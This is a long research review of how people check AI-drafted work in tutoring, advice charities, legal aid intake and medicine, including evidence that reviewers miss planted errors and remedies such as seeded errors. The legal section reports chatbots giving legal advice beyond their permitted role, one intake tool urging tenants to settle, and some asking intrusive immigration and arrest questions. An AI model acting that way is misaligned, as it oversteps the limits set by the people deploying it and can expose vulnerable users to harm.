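The tool described in *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) offers the tutor three possible replies and never writes to the pupil. The tutor can choose one, edit it or ask for new ones. Choosing takes a little more thought than approving a single finished draft, which might reduce complacency. But a tutor can still pick the first reply without reading the others, and all three could rest on one misunderstanding of the pupil's mistake.

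In a randomized trial with 1,000 elementary school pupils in spring 2024, pupils whose tutors had the tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master a session's topic. The gain was 9 points for pupils of lower-rated and less experienced tutors. Tutors with the tool more often asked pupils to explain their thinking, while those without it relied more on general encouragement. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year. Tutors found it helpful but complained that its language didn't always suit the pupil's age. The researchers roughly estimated that a full year with the tool would raise scores on a standard test by a tiny amount, 0.024 standard deviations.

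Models have improved a lot since then, so a new trial might find a larger effect. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed research up to October 2025, also concluded that AI support can be especially useful for weaker tutors. Its November update (SCALE Initiative, 2026) covers 52 studies, up from 20, but research on tools for pupils has grown faster than research on tools for educators.

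The gains for weaker tutors complicate the choice of who should supervise an AI like LearnLM, because inexperienced tutors may learn the most from good drafts but be the least able to recognize bad ones. In the LearnLM trial, where 15 of the 17 tutors had taught for at least six years, tutors approved 74% of drafts unchanged. If a company used cheaper, less experienced tutors, that share might rise, but it could be because they missed more of the bad drafts.

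### What reaches the class teacher

The online tutor is responsible for a chat that lasts a few minutes, while Sarah's class teacher is responsible for her maths all year. The teacher gets a dashboard from Eedi that shows the misconceptions of the class and of each pupil, along with data on effort and proficiency. The researchers don't describe any summary of the chats going to the teacher. As far as the paper shows, the teacher could learn that Sarah got a sign wrong, but not whether she understood it after one question or gave up after six.

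A report on tutoring could also easily mislead the teacher. After a chat with LearnLM, 95% of pupils got at least one question on the topic right, but 67% would have done so by guessing. Only 66% then got the first question on the next topic right. If the dashboard marked a misconception as resolved after one correct answer on the original topic, the teacher would move on too soon with some pupils. It would be safer to wait for a correct answer on another day, and to alert the teacher to any pupil who keeps needing help with the same mistake.

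Teachers also have to use the reports. Eedi's newsletter compares two trials of its whole platform, both without the AI tutor. In the successful one, teachers used the data in lessons, for example by starting the next day with the homework question that most pupils got wrong. Pupils showed no clear benefit after six months but were ahead by about 0.3 standard deviations after two years. In the other trial, only 33% of teachers used Eedi in the classroom, and the effect was smaller and not statistically significant.

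Eedi plausibly attributes the difference to how teachers used the platform, but the schools may have differed in other ways. Keen teachers probably look at dashboards more and would teach better even without them. *Evaluation of Whizz Education* (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026) found about one month of extra progress from a different maths tutoring system that sends teachers live reports. That trial had more than 10,000 pupils, but it tested the tutoring and the reports together.

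To separate the effect of the reports from that of the tutoring, researchers could give every class the same tutoring and randomly choose which teachers get the reports. J-PAL's *Bridging the Gap* describes a trial of Eedi planned for about 236 classes in the 2026–27 school year, and a trial of that size could include this comparison. The trial should also record how often teachers open the reports and whether they change a lesson because of them.

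## Supervised answers and client intake in advice charities and legal aid

Caddy, an AI tool at the UK charity Citizens Advice, drafts answers for advisers, and clients never talk to it. Some legal aid offices in the United States are trying a riskier use of AI, in which assistants interview people who want a lawyer. In a randomized trial, advisers using Caddy got answers faster and felt more confident. In tests on invented cases, the intake assistants rarely turned away people who qualified. But there seems to be no published study of whether either kind of tool left clients better off.

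### How Caddy works

Citizens Advice is a network of about 250 local charities in England and Wales that help people with benefits, debt, housing and similar problems. A trainee adviser who gets stuck messages a supervisor, and supervisors have more of these questions than they can comfortably answer. The branch that covers Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford built Caddy to speed this up, and i.AI, the UK government's AI team, later joined in. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* sets out the steps, which might go like this for an invented client:

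1. The client tells her adviser that her partner has moved out and that she is behind with her council tax, a local tax on homes.
2. The adviser asks Caddy what help she can get.
3. Caddy searches the government's website and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and drafts an answer with links. It might suggest the discount for people who live alone.
4. A supervisor reads the draft, adds any comments, and clicks thumbs up or thumbs down.
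5. The adviser sees the answer only if the supervisor approved it. Otherwise he sees just the supervisor's comments, according to *Introducing Caddy*, the tool's documentation.
6. The adviser explains the answer to the client in his own words.

This is review before sending with an extra human in the chain. The supervisor knows the rules but relies on the adviser, who knows the client, to include the relevant facts in the question. If the adviser forgot to mention that the client's adult son still lives with her, the supervisor could approve an answer that is right in general but wrong for her, and only the adviser would be able to notice.

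### The Caddy trial

The government's web page *Caddy* gives the results in a few lines, and UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant* adds that they come from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used the tool:

- 80% of Caddy's answers were good enough to pass to advisers without revision.
- Advisers usually had a checked answer within about four minutes. Stanford Legal Design Lab gives the earlier figure as ten.
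- Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely as the control group to say they were confident in the advice they gave.
- They were 1.5 times as likely to say they could resolve the client's problem.

The government's page reports the last result as advisers being "1.5 times more likely to resolve client issues", but UKAuthority's account shows that this was the advisers' own opinion. Neither source gives the number of advisers, how the researchers assigned them to groups, or the percentages behind the ratios. "Twice as likely" could mean a rise from 40% to 80% or from 5% to 10%. Confidence is also a poor measure of accuracy, because an adviser feels just as confident about a wrong answer if a supervisor has approved it.

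The 80% is the share of answers that supervisors accepted, though Stanford Legal Design Lab treats it as the share that were correct. Nobody has published a second check of the accepted answers. The true error rate could be higher than 20% if supervisors missed mistakes, or lower if some of their revisions only improved the wording.

The time saved helps a client waiting on the phone, but it doesn't necessarily ease the shortage of supervisors that Caddy was built to address. An adviser could get an answer six minutes sooner while the supervisor spends just as long on it as before, and the published results don't include supervisors' time.

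Some answers failed partly because Caddy could search only two websites, which didn't always cover specialist benefit and debt cases, and partly because it did badly with vague questions. For example, the answer to "Can my client get help with council tax?" depends on who lives in the house. The team planned to add sources, train advisers to ask better questions and let Caddy ask follow-up questions.

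### From every answer to some

At first a supervisor checked every answer, and i.AI kept that rule when it took Caddy to more offices. In March 2025, Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice described plans to relax it. Experienced advisers might approve low-risk answers themselves. Answers from a vetted bank might need no review, and the bank could eventually supply a chatbot for the public. In *Building Caddy*, published the same month by SCVO, a Scottish charity body, he defended the supervisor as "a crucial safeguard" but confirmed plans to automate answers that are consistently correct.

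Caddy seems to have moved from having staff review every answer to having them review only some. A newer government page, *Building better frontline services*, describes a tool that "routes responses for human checks when needed", but gives no rule for when a check is needed. In July 2026 the older page still described staff as always reviewing Caddy's answers. By then more than 40 offices were using Caddy, 70 more were waiting for it, and 90% of advisers approved of it.

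Supervisors in the trial saw every answer, so the trial can't show how well selective checking would work. Based on its 80% figure, about 200 of every 1,000 answers would need a supervisor's changes. If supervisors checked a random half, about 100 of those 200 would reach advisers uncorrected. To reduce that to 10, a rule for choosing which answers to check would have to send 190 of the 200 to a supervisor. i.AI could test any proposed rule on past answers, since it should already have the supervisors' verdicts on them.

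Immigration questions are a special case because UK organizations need accreditation to give immigration advice. Pearson argues that Caddy complies because it never advises anyone directly and a supervisor at an accredited organization validates each answer. That argument doesn't cover answers sent without a supervisor's review, so offices would do well to keep having supervisors check every immigration answer.

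### Letters that confirm debt advice

The Money Advice Trust, a charity, runs National Debtline, which advises people in Britain by phone. After a call, the client gets a letter confirming the advice, and the current automated letters are often long, generic and hard to act on. Money Advice Trust's *MaPS Transformation Grant* (2026) reports two pilots in which an AI wrote the letters from the call transcript and the client's record. Twenty advisers took part in each pilot and judged letters about advice they had given:

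| Share of letters that | First pilot (191 letters) | Second pilot (370 letters) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated the advice correctly | 72.8% | 81.1% |
| Left out something the adviser expected | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Included something that didn't belong | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Had inaccurate or confusing language | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| Had none of these faults | 34.6% | 46.2% |

Advisers also rated 48.1% of letters fine to send unedited and 7.3% unsuitable even after a quick edit. The rest needed at most two or three minutes of work. These ratings seem to come from the second pilot, in which 18.9% of letters misreported the advice. If so, advisers rated at least 11.6% of letters sendable, either unedited or after a quick edit, even though they misreported the advice.

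A serious error can be quick to fix. Suppose an adviser told a client to pay her council tax before her credit card, and the letter to her reverses the order. The adviser can correct it in ten seconds, but if nobody reads the letter, the client could end up with bailiffs at the door. Editing time is useful for planning staff hours, but not for deciding which letters can go out unread.

The adviser is an unusually good reviewer of the letter because, unlike the doctors who checked g-AMIE's cases, he was part of the conversation. He only has to remember what he said, so he should probably read the letter the same day. But he is badly placed to catch mistakes in his own advice, because a letter that accurately repeats bad advice will look right to him.

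Writing for the Trust in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters*, Joseph (2026) says that someone must always review the output, but the Trust's slides leave the level of human oversight to be decided. The editing times don't include reading the letters, which would take 33 hours for 1,000 letters at two minutes each.

The advisers didn't rate the old letters in the same way, so the pilots can't show that the new ones are better. The Trust plans to compare versions with clients, which should show whether a clearer letter gets more people to act on the advice.

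### Screening tenants in Missouri

US legal aid offices give free legal help to people on low incomes, but they can't help everyone who asks. Intake is the interview used to decide who qualifies, and callers can wait hours for it. Steenhuis and Westermann built an online version for tenants in Missouri, described in *Getting in the Door* (2024). Fixed rules checked income and location. A language model then compared the tenant's story with the list of cases the local office accepts. It could ask up to ten questions before giving a provisional answer such as "you probably qualify".

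The researchers ran eight models on 16 invented stories under the rules of three offices, for 384 decisions in total. The models asked 83 unnecessary questions and wrongly accepted 49 cases, but they wrongly turned someone away in only three of the 184 cases where they could have made that mistake. This is the better balance of errors, because someone wrongly turned away could lose her home, while a wrong acceptance wastes a phone call.

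The models were weaker at interviewing. A supervising attorney read 11 simulated conversations and thought the result was right in eight, but found that useful questions were missing in seven. In the main test, the best model also failed to infer that a tenant who writes "I need help fighting this in court" may well have a trial date.

The Missouri tool ended by giving the tenant a website and phone number for a full intake. As the paper describes it, nothing she had typed went to the office, so she would have to explain her situation again.

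### FETCH and the questions it didn't ask

The Oregon State Bar has since worked with Quinten Steenhuis on FETCH, which sorts people's problems into legal categories and refers them to a lawyer. Steenhuis (2025) explains in *That's So FETCH* that the category matters because people sent to the wrong place may miss a deadline, or lose their housing or custody of their children, while they wait for the right help.

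For *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, Steenhuis and Harvey (2026) wrote 200 test cases with an AI's help, each leaving out a fact that should change the category. FETCH asked a question that would bring out the missing fact in 138 cases (69%), but in only 2 of the 20 involving domestic violence. In one of the domestic violence cases, a woman asks for advice on separating from her partner but doesn't mention that the partner has cut off her access to their bank account.

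Specialists recommend asking about abuse in every family law intake. Steenhuis and Harvey are considering a fixed question, which would do this more reliably than leaving it to a model case by case.

The follow-up questions were worth asking, since among the 138 cases the new fact corrected 18 wrong categories and made 4 right ones wrong. But in four employment cases, the follow-up answers showed that a state agency had scheduled a hearing, and FETCH still left the case in the general employment category. A lawyer who saw only the category would not know about the hearing.

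Real applicants will probably reveal less than these tests suggest. The simulation supplied the missing fact whenever FETCH asked a relevant question, but a woman who is afraid of her partner may not answer, especially if he can read her phone. The live tool shows a phone number on every screen, including the error screens, so she can also seek help by phone.

### Live services without results

Several offices have gone beyond tests. Paladin's *Triage, Referral, and Intake the AI Way*, an account of a conference session, describes a pilot in Virginia, where legal aid staff handle about 18,000 calls a year and callers wait up to two hours. An AI voice system asks callers about their problem, classifies it and can pass it to a paralegal. The system also checks for conflicts of interest and fills in the case record, according to Citizen Portal's *Virginia Legal Aid Society pilots voice-based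 AI intake after $900,000 gift* (2026), an AI-written summary of a panel discussion.

In rural Missouri, applicants to Mid-Missouri Legal Services type their problem in their own words and can overrule the AI's classification. They can also choose when the office phones them, which is sensible because its callbacks often went unanswered.

None of these services seems to have published results by early December 2026. For *Innovating for Access* (2026), Behnke interviewed legal aid staff, technology vendors and other experts in late 2025. Some offices had built tools or were building them, while others didn't know where to start.

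A trial of intake would be fairly simple to design. An office could offer the assistant to a random half of the callers on hold, then record how many in each half reached a lawyer before their court date and how many kept their homes. The Centre for Homelessness Impact in the UK is running a similar randomized trial of a chatbot that gives housing advice directly to the public. The trial will measure whether the chatbot reduces the number of people whom councils have a legal duty to help with homelessness.

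### What a lawyer needs from the chat

Stanford Legal Design Lab's *Legal Aid Intake & Screening AI* (2025) describes a prototype that students built with the Legal Aid Society of San Bernardino in California. The assistant interviews tenants and sends staff a summary, a list of urgent points and the full transcript. It can't refuse anyone or give legal advice. In 16 invented cases, it never turned away a tenant who qualified, but early versions omitted questions about court papers and hearing dates. Staff and volunteers tried it by playing clients, and no real client used it.

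A good handoff from such a chat would include the following, here for an invented tenant:

- Deadlines. She received court papers on Monday, and they give a hearing date of the 24th. The assistant should copy dates exactly and list any that it couldn't find.
- The other side. Her landlord is Paul Reyes, and a company called Lakeview Homes manages the building. The office needs both names to check for conflicts of interest.
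- Documents. She has sent photos of the court papers and the lease, but not of the earlier notice.
- Her own words. She wrote that he "says he'll change the locks on Friday". A summary could easily shorten this to "eviction case, hearing on the 24th".
- What the assistant told her. It said that she probably qualifies and that someone would call within one business day, so she may have stopped looking for help elsewhere.

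The office should receive the names of both parties before anything else. In a divorce, the husband may already be the office's client, and a lawyer who reads the wife's story before finding this out will have learned things the lawyer can't use or forget. Software could hold back the rest of the chat until the office has checked the names and found no conflict of interest.

The lawyer should also ask what other chatbots have told the client. *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026), a national poll by AdviceUK, found that 35% of UK adults had used an AI tool for advice on a problem such as debt, housing or a legal issue. Citizens Advice reports that its advisers have trouble with clients who don't believe them.

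Responsibility is harder to assign here than in a clinic, where a patient using the chatbot already has a doctor. This tenant has no lawyer until the office accepts her case, and if she chats on Wednesday, the office may not have decided by the time the locks change on Friday. The San Bernardino prototype gives people with an urgent court date a hotline number, which helps only if they know the date is urgent. It would be safer for the assistant to alert a named staff member whenever a tenant mentions a lockout or a date within the next week.

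### Legal advice from someone who isn't a lawyer

US states prohibit the unauthorized practice of law. Anyone may give general legal information, but only a licensed lawyer may apply the law to a person's situation. Telling a tenant that evictions can be contested in court is information, while telling her to reply by Friday and tell the judge about the mould is advice. Drafting the reply for her usually counts as practicing law too.

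Intake assistants have to stay on the permitted side of this line, but they don't do so by default. The first version of the Missouri tool suggested that tenants work things out with their landlords, until the researchers told the model that its only task was to check eligibility. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) gave 23 general chatbots requests based on 65 court cases, and 58.4% of the answers contained legal advice. They wrote the requests to invite advice, so the share in ordinary conversations could be much lower. They also used an AI to label the answers, and it agreed with human labellers less than the humans agreed with each other.

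Newer models gave advice more often. Claude Fable 5's rate was 36 percentage points higher than the older Claude Haiku 4.5's, after Anthropic stopped telling its models to avoid specific legal advice. An office that replaces the model behind its intake tool should therefore retest whether the tool gives advice.

Courts are still considering whether a chatbot can break these rules. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person.

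Comments from four lawyers who reviewed some of the transcripts suggest that the rule is justified. Their main complaint was that the chatbots didn't ask for facts that mattered. For example, the chatbots suggested options such as filing for bankruptcy to homeowners who wanted to stop a forced sale, without first asking, as a lawyer would, about their finances and whether they would do better to sell the house themselves.

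But strict compliance can also hurt people. An assistant that isn't allowed to apply the law to the tenant's case might be unable to tell her to reply by Friday, which could be the most useful advice she gets. A lawyer could write a general notice telling every tenant with court papers that a deadline applies and giving a number to call today. Another option is to have a lawyer review the assistant's work before it reaches the user. *In With the Old* (2026) describes a feature of LawHelp Interactive, an online service for completing legal forms, that lets a legal aid lawyer review and edit a user's answers. The paper suggests adding an AI's assessment of the user's draft statement, which would go to the lawyer and not straight to the user.

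### Keeping the chat confidential

What a client tells a lawyer is confidential, and the other side usually can't force either of them to reveal it. A person who confides in a general chatbot has neither protection. The immigration lawyer who worked with Escher and colleagues objected to a chatbot that asked a user about overstayed visas and past arrests, information that could help the government deport someone. Several other models asked whether the user or a relative had been deported before.

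A legal aid office's own assistant is in a better position, since lawyers owe confidentiality to people who ask them for help as well as to clients. The office still has to control what its software supplier stores and who can read it. Partly for this reason, Lone Star Legal Aid in Texas decided in 2026 to run AI on its own premises. An assistant can also ask for less information. It has to establish that a case involves immigration to send it to the right lawyer, but it can leave questions about arrests to her.

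Protecting clients' confidentiality can make it harder to check for conflicts of interest. Steenhuis and Westermann asked tenants to leave out anything that could identify them, which protected their privacy but kept the office from checking the landlord's name. An ordinary form could collect the names and send them straight to the office's case records without passing them to the AI.

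## Whether professionals catch the AI's errors and what helps them

Researchers can measure how well professionals check AI drafts by planting errors in them and counting how many the professionals miss. When one team did this with replies to patients, primary care doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, and most of the doctors considered the drafts safe to use. Several remedies have some support. Planting errors as a routine part of the job has the longest record, but that record comes from airport security and laboratory experiments. There seems to be no published trial of it on people who check AI drafts.

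### Four faulty replies out of 18

Many US patients write to their doctors through a patient portal, a secure website linked to their medical record. In 2025, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 portal messages. It was a simulation, so no reply went to a real patient. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

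- a typing error in the name of a medicine
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis treated as a stomach bug

Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by too little insulin. A child with it needs hospital treatment at once. The child may vomit, as with a stomach bug, but may also be very thirsty and breathe fast and deeply. The draft gave general advice about stomach viruses, and only five of the 20 doctors noticed what was missing.

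At least 13 of the 20 doctors (65%) missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without any edits, so at least a fifth edited each draft but left the error in. A clinic that counts edits to check whether its doctors are paying attention would not have flagged those doctors.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one of the 20 doctors had good reason to be so confident, though most of the 14 other drafts were presumably fine, so the doctors' impression was mostly accurate.

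All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the study can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had written their own replies. They might also have been more careful with real patients. On the other hand, more than one draft in five was faulty. A clinic would be unlikely to use a tool with that many errors, and people find errors harder to spot when they are rarer.

### The complaint about editing

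Clinicians who use AI-drafted replies at work mostly complain about problems other than errors. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies. In seven of them, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote drafts in live medical records, and staff used no more than 20% of the drafts on average. The studies found no significant change in reply time, and in one of them doctors spent longer reading. Drafts were longer than clinicians' own replies in every study that compared the two. Yet staff felt the tool made their work easier.

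Later evidence is similar. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians had to edit nearly all the drafts they used. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 staff in a New York health system used 19.4% of drafts over almost a year. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that got no reply.

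NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, which implies that a reply takes a little under five minutes. If staff save that time only on the one draft in five that they use, spending five seconds on each of the other four cancels the saving.

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, estimated how much editing AI-drafted replies to patients would need, without showing busy doctors the drafts. They used 144,000 of their 146,000 patient-clinician exchanges from a large US hospital system to train models. The hospital system wasn't using AI drafts for live messages. For the evaluation, clinicians wrote replies to a few hundred messages, and another AI compared these with the drafts to estimate how much a clinician would have to add and delete.

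The best drafts came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro when it was given instructions on what a good reply covers. They included about 43% of the content that the clinicians had written, but only about 20% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians'. Seegmiller and colleagues combine these figures into a score of 26%, which they interpret as the share of editing that the drafts would save.

That score looks less poor beside the 24% for another clinician's reply. Clinicians evidently answer the same message in very different ways. Some, for instance, think that telling patients what to do if they get worse isn't worth the burden it puts on them. The score therefore reflects personal preference as well as quality, and a sound reply in a colleague's style could score as badly as a dangerous one.

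Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, compared with only 2% for the smaller models when they had no special instructions, a difference that matters for safety. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who complained of constant nausea. The AI wrote about adjusting her diet, while the doctor asked whether she might be pregnant. Dartmouth also warns that editing a draft may take doctors longer than writing from scratch, but the researchers haven't measured the time yet.

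A doctor can easily edit a draft too much and check it too little, because while he is shortening it and making it sound more like himself, he is thinking about the wording rather than looking for errors. Staff who can ignore a draft also presumably discard the obviously bad ones, so the remaining errors are in drafts that look good.

### Why errors get past a careful reader

Complacency comes partly from divided attention, which is likely when a doctor answers messages between appointments. Attention can also drift when there is nothing else to do. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for targets that were either common or rare, and concluded that mind wandering was the main reason they missed the rare ones.

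Fluent writing probably makes an AI's errors harder for professionals to catch. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that an AI's fluent explanations make its advice seem more credible. That is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that tested it directly.

People also defer to an AI that gives only ratings and no written text. The same review describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still did much worse with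 a wrong suggestion than the least experienced did with a right one.

The evidence on time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong AI advice made them abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above or below 25%. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must be higher. The experts abandoned correct judgements about as often with a time limit as without one, but their errors were larger with the limit.

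The effect of rarity has the most research behind it. Breast screening finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, and airport screeners hardly ever see a bomb. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment with artificial baggage images in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and baggage screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare.

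People who rarely find a target tend to stop looking sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one. Slowing them down doesn't reliably help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed, such as a forced delay before answering and live feedback on which parts of the picture people had not yet looked at. Adding a second reader gave mixed results. In one experiment, the two people tended to miss the same targets, so a clinic shouldn't assume that having two people check will halve its errors.

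In these experiments, people looked for something visible in a picture. When a reply fails to mention hospital, nothing in the text marks the omission, so readers have to think of the missing sentence themselves. Rare omissions in text may therefore be even easier to miss than rare targets in pictures, although no experiment seems to have compared them. Errors also become rarer as AI models improve.

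### Doctors given wrong advice at random

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the doctors got the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

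| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Difference after adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These are averages over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, they must have lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points in the cases where they appeared. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the advice, which was optional, so the effect on those who did was probably larger still. However, every doctor had access to ChatGPT, so we can't tell from the trial whether doctors with faulty advice did worse than they would have with no advice.

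All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Training is the easiest remedy for hospitals to adopt, and this result suggests that it isn't enough. But the study had no untrained comparison group, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. The course is also time-consuming, at 400 hours in total for a clinic with 20 doctors.

### Remedies and who has tested them

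| Remedy | Who has tested it | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Doctors, but with no untrained group | About 20 hours per doctor |
| Planting known errors | Students, baggage screeners and cytologists, none of them checking AI drafts | Extra drafts to read, and some needless corrections |
| Recording one's own judgement first | 70 doctors, randomized | About a minute per case |
| Marking doubtful advice | 72 doctors, randomized | Needless warnings, and too much trust in unmarked advice |
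| Linking claims to sources | 46 doctors, not randomized | Wrong answers become more convincing |
| Sending only risky drafts for review | Apparently no trial yet | Nobody reads the errors that the software misses |

None of this evidence comes from therapists, tutors or legal advisers. Their work differs from diagnosis, but they read similarly fluent drafts under similar pressure, so it seems reasonable to start with what has worked for doctors.

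### Planting errors on purpose

If people miss errors because errors are rare, one solution is to make errors more common. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. People then found more of the rare targets, but also reported more targets that weren't there.

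Becker and colleagues tried a version that would fit more easily into a working day. Their 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, only a tenth of which contained one. Some students got 50 extra displays scattered among these, all with a T, and after each one the computer circled the T in red. The other students got a burst like Wolfe's. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did without the extra ones. False reports stayed rare, and the students took only about 8% longer to decide that a display had no T.

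In a further experiment, students had to look for both Ts and Os, and the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the planted displays. A clinic that planted only wrong doses might therefore make doctors better at spotting wrong doses but no better at noticing a missed emergency. Another experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets feel more common, not from the feedback itself.

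Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, got a more discouraging result. Volunteers looked for fuzzy discs that resembled tumours, and planted images raised the share containing a target from 4% to 44%. Planting led to more hits but also more false reports than having two people read every image, which took the same amount of work. The volunteers apparently became more suspicious but no better at telling a target from a harmless spot. Chen and Howe decided against recommending a clinical trial. They mention, however, two studies, one of baggage screeners and one of cytologists, who look for cancer cells under a microscope, in which short periods of frequent targets also improved real skill.

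More suspicion would do less harm with AI drafts than in breast screening. A false alarm in screening can frighten a woman and lead to a biopsy, while a doctor who is too suspicious of a draft wastes a minute or adds a warning the patient didn't need.

Airports in many countries already use software that routinely inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. But screeners recognize some of the pictures as fake, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, because the image has visible flaws or the weapon is somewhere no terrorist would put it. In a similar test with AI drafts, the most realistic errors to plant would be ones that the AI really made and that earlier reviewers caught.

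At the students' rate of one planted display for every five real ones, a doctor who reviews 50 drafts a day would get ten more, which would take five minutes at 30 seconds each. If the doctor approved a planted error, the software would have to keep it from reaching a patient and immediately tell the doctor what they missed. Staff should know about the planted errors, since a doctor who discovers them by accident may reasonably feel tricked.

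### How many planted errors it takes to measure a miss rate

Planted errors also let a clinic estimate how many errors a reviewer misses, and this is useful even if planting does nothing for vigilance. Suppose a doctor misses a share *p* of the errors in front of him, and the clinic plants *n* of them. The share he misses in the test will usually fall within this distance of the true one, where "usually" means 95% of the time:

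margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Turning that round gives the number of planted errors needed for a chosen margin:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/margin²

If the doctor misses two thirds of errors, like the average doctor in Biro and colleagues' simulation, and the clinic wants to know this to within 10 percentage points, then *n* = 3.84 × 0.222/0.01, or about 86. Other cases work out like this:

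| True miss rate | Planted errors for a margin of 10 points | For a margin of 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 35 | 139 |
| 30% | 81 | 323 |
| 67% | 86 | 342 |

The formula is only approximate when the miss rate is low and few errors are planted. A doctor who catches all 30 planted errors could still be missing up to about 10% of similar errors in general.

The four errors in the simulation were enough to show that doctors in general miss a lot, but too few to measure any one doctor's miss rate precisely. A doctor who missed two of the four could have a true miss rate anywhere from 7% to 93%. A certification-style test can be more precise. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes one for airport screeners with 64 forbidden items in 128 bags, which gives a margin of error of about 11 or 12 points. But half of those bags contained a forbidden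 item, and people miss fewer targets when targets are common, so such a test probably underestimates how often a screener misses items in ordinary work. Spreading planted errors thinly through normal work gives a more accurate estimate.

At one planted error a day, a doctor would take about four months to reach 86. Ten doctors would take nine working days, but the clinic would then have an average only for the team, not for each doctor. I expect most clinics to need only the team average, because they have to decide whether the review works at all before they consider which doctors do it poorly.

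A clinic that knows its reviewers' miss rate can estimate how many real errors got through. Suppose reviewers correct 30 serious errors a month and catch a third of the planted ones. The drafts probably contained about 90 serious errors, and 60 of them reached patients. If the miss rate has a margin of error of 10 percentage points, the number that reached patients could be from about 40 to 100. The calculation assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, but it is still much better than counting only the errors that reviewers caught, as the LearnLM trial did.

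### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

If a doctor writes down his own answer before seeing the AI's, the AI's answer can't influence it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI that checks software for security flaws, cites earlier research in which answering first made people less likely to rely too much on an AI.

The best test with doctors found no clear advantage to either seeing the AI's analysis first or answering first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis at the start. The others wrote down their own answers, then saw the analysis and could revise what they had written. In both groups, the AI could also compare its answers with the doctor's and point out where they disagreed.

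| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Own answer first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

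Recording one's own judgement first may still help. The AI in this trial was usually right, so doctors who relied on it did well. Recording a judgement first is meant to protect doctors when the AI is wrong, but the trial had no planted errors to test this. A trial that compared the two orders using the faulty advice from the Pakistani study would show whether it works.

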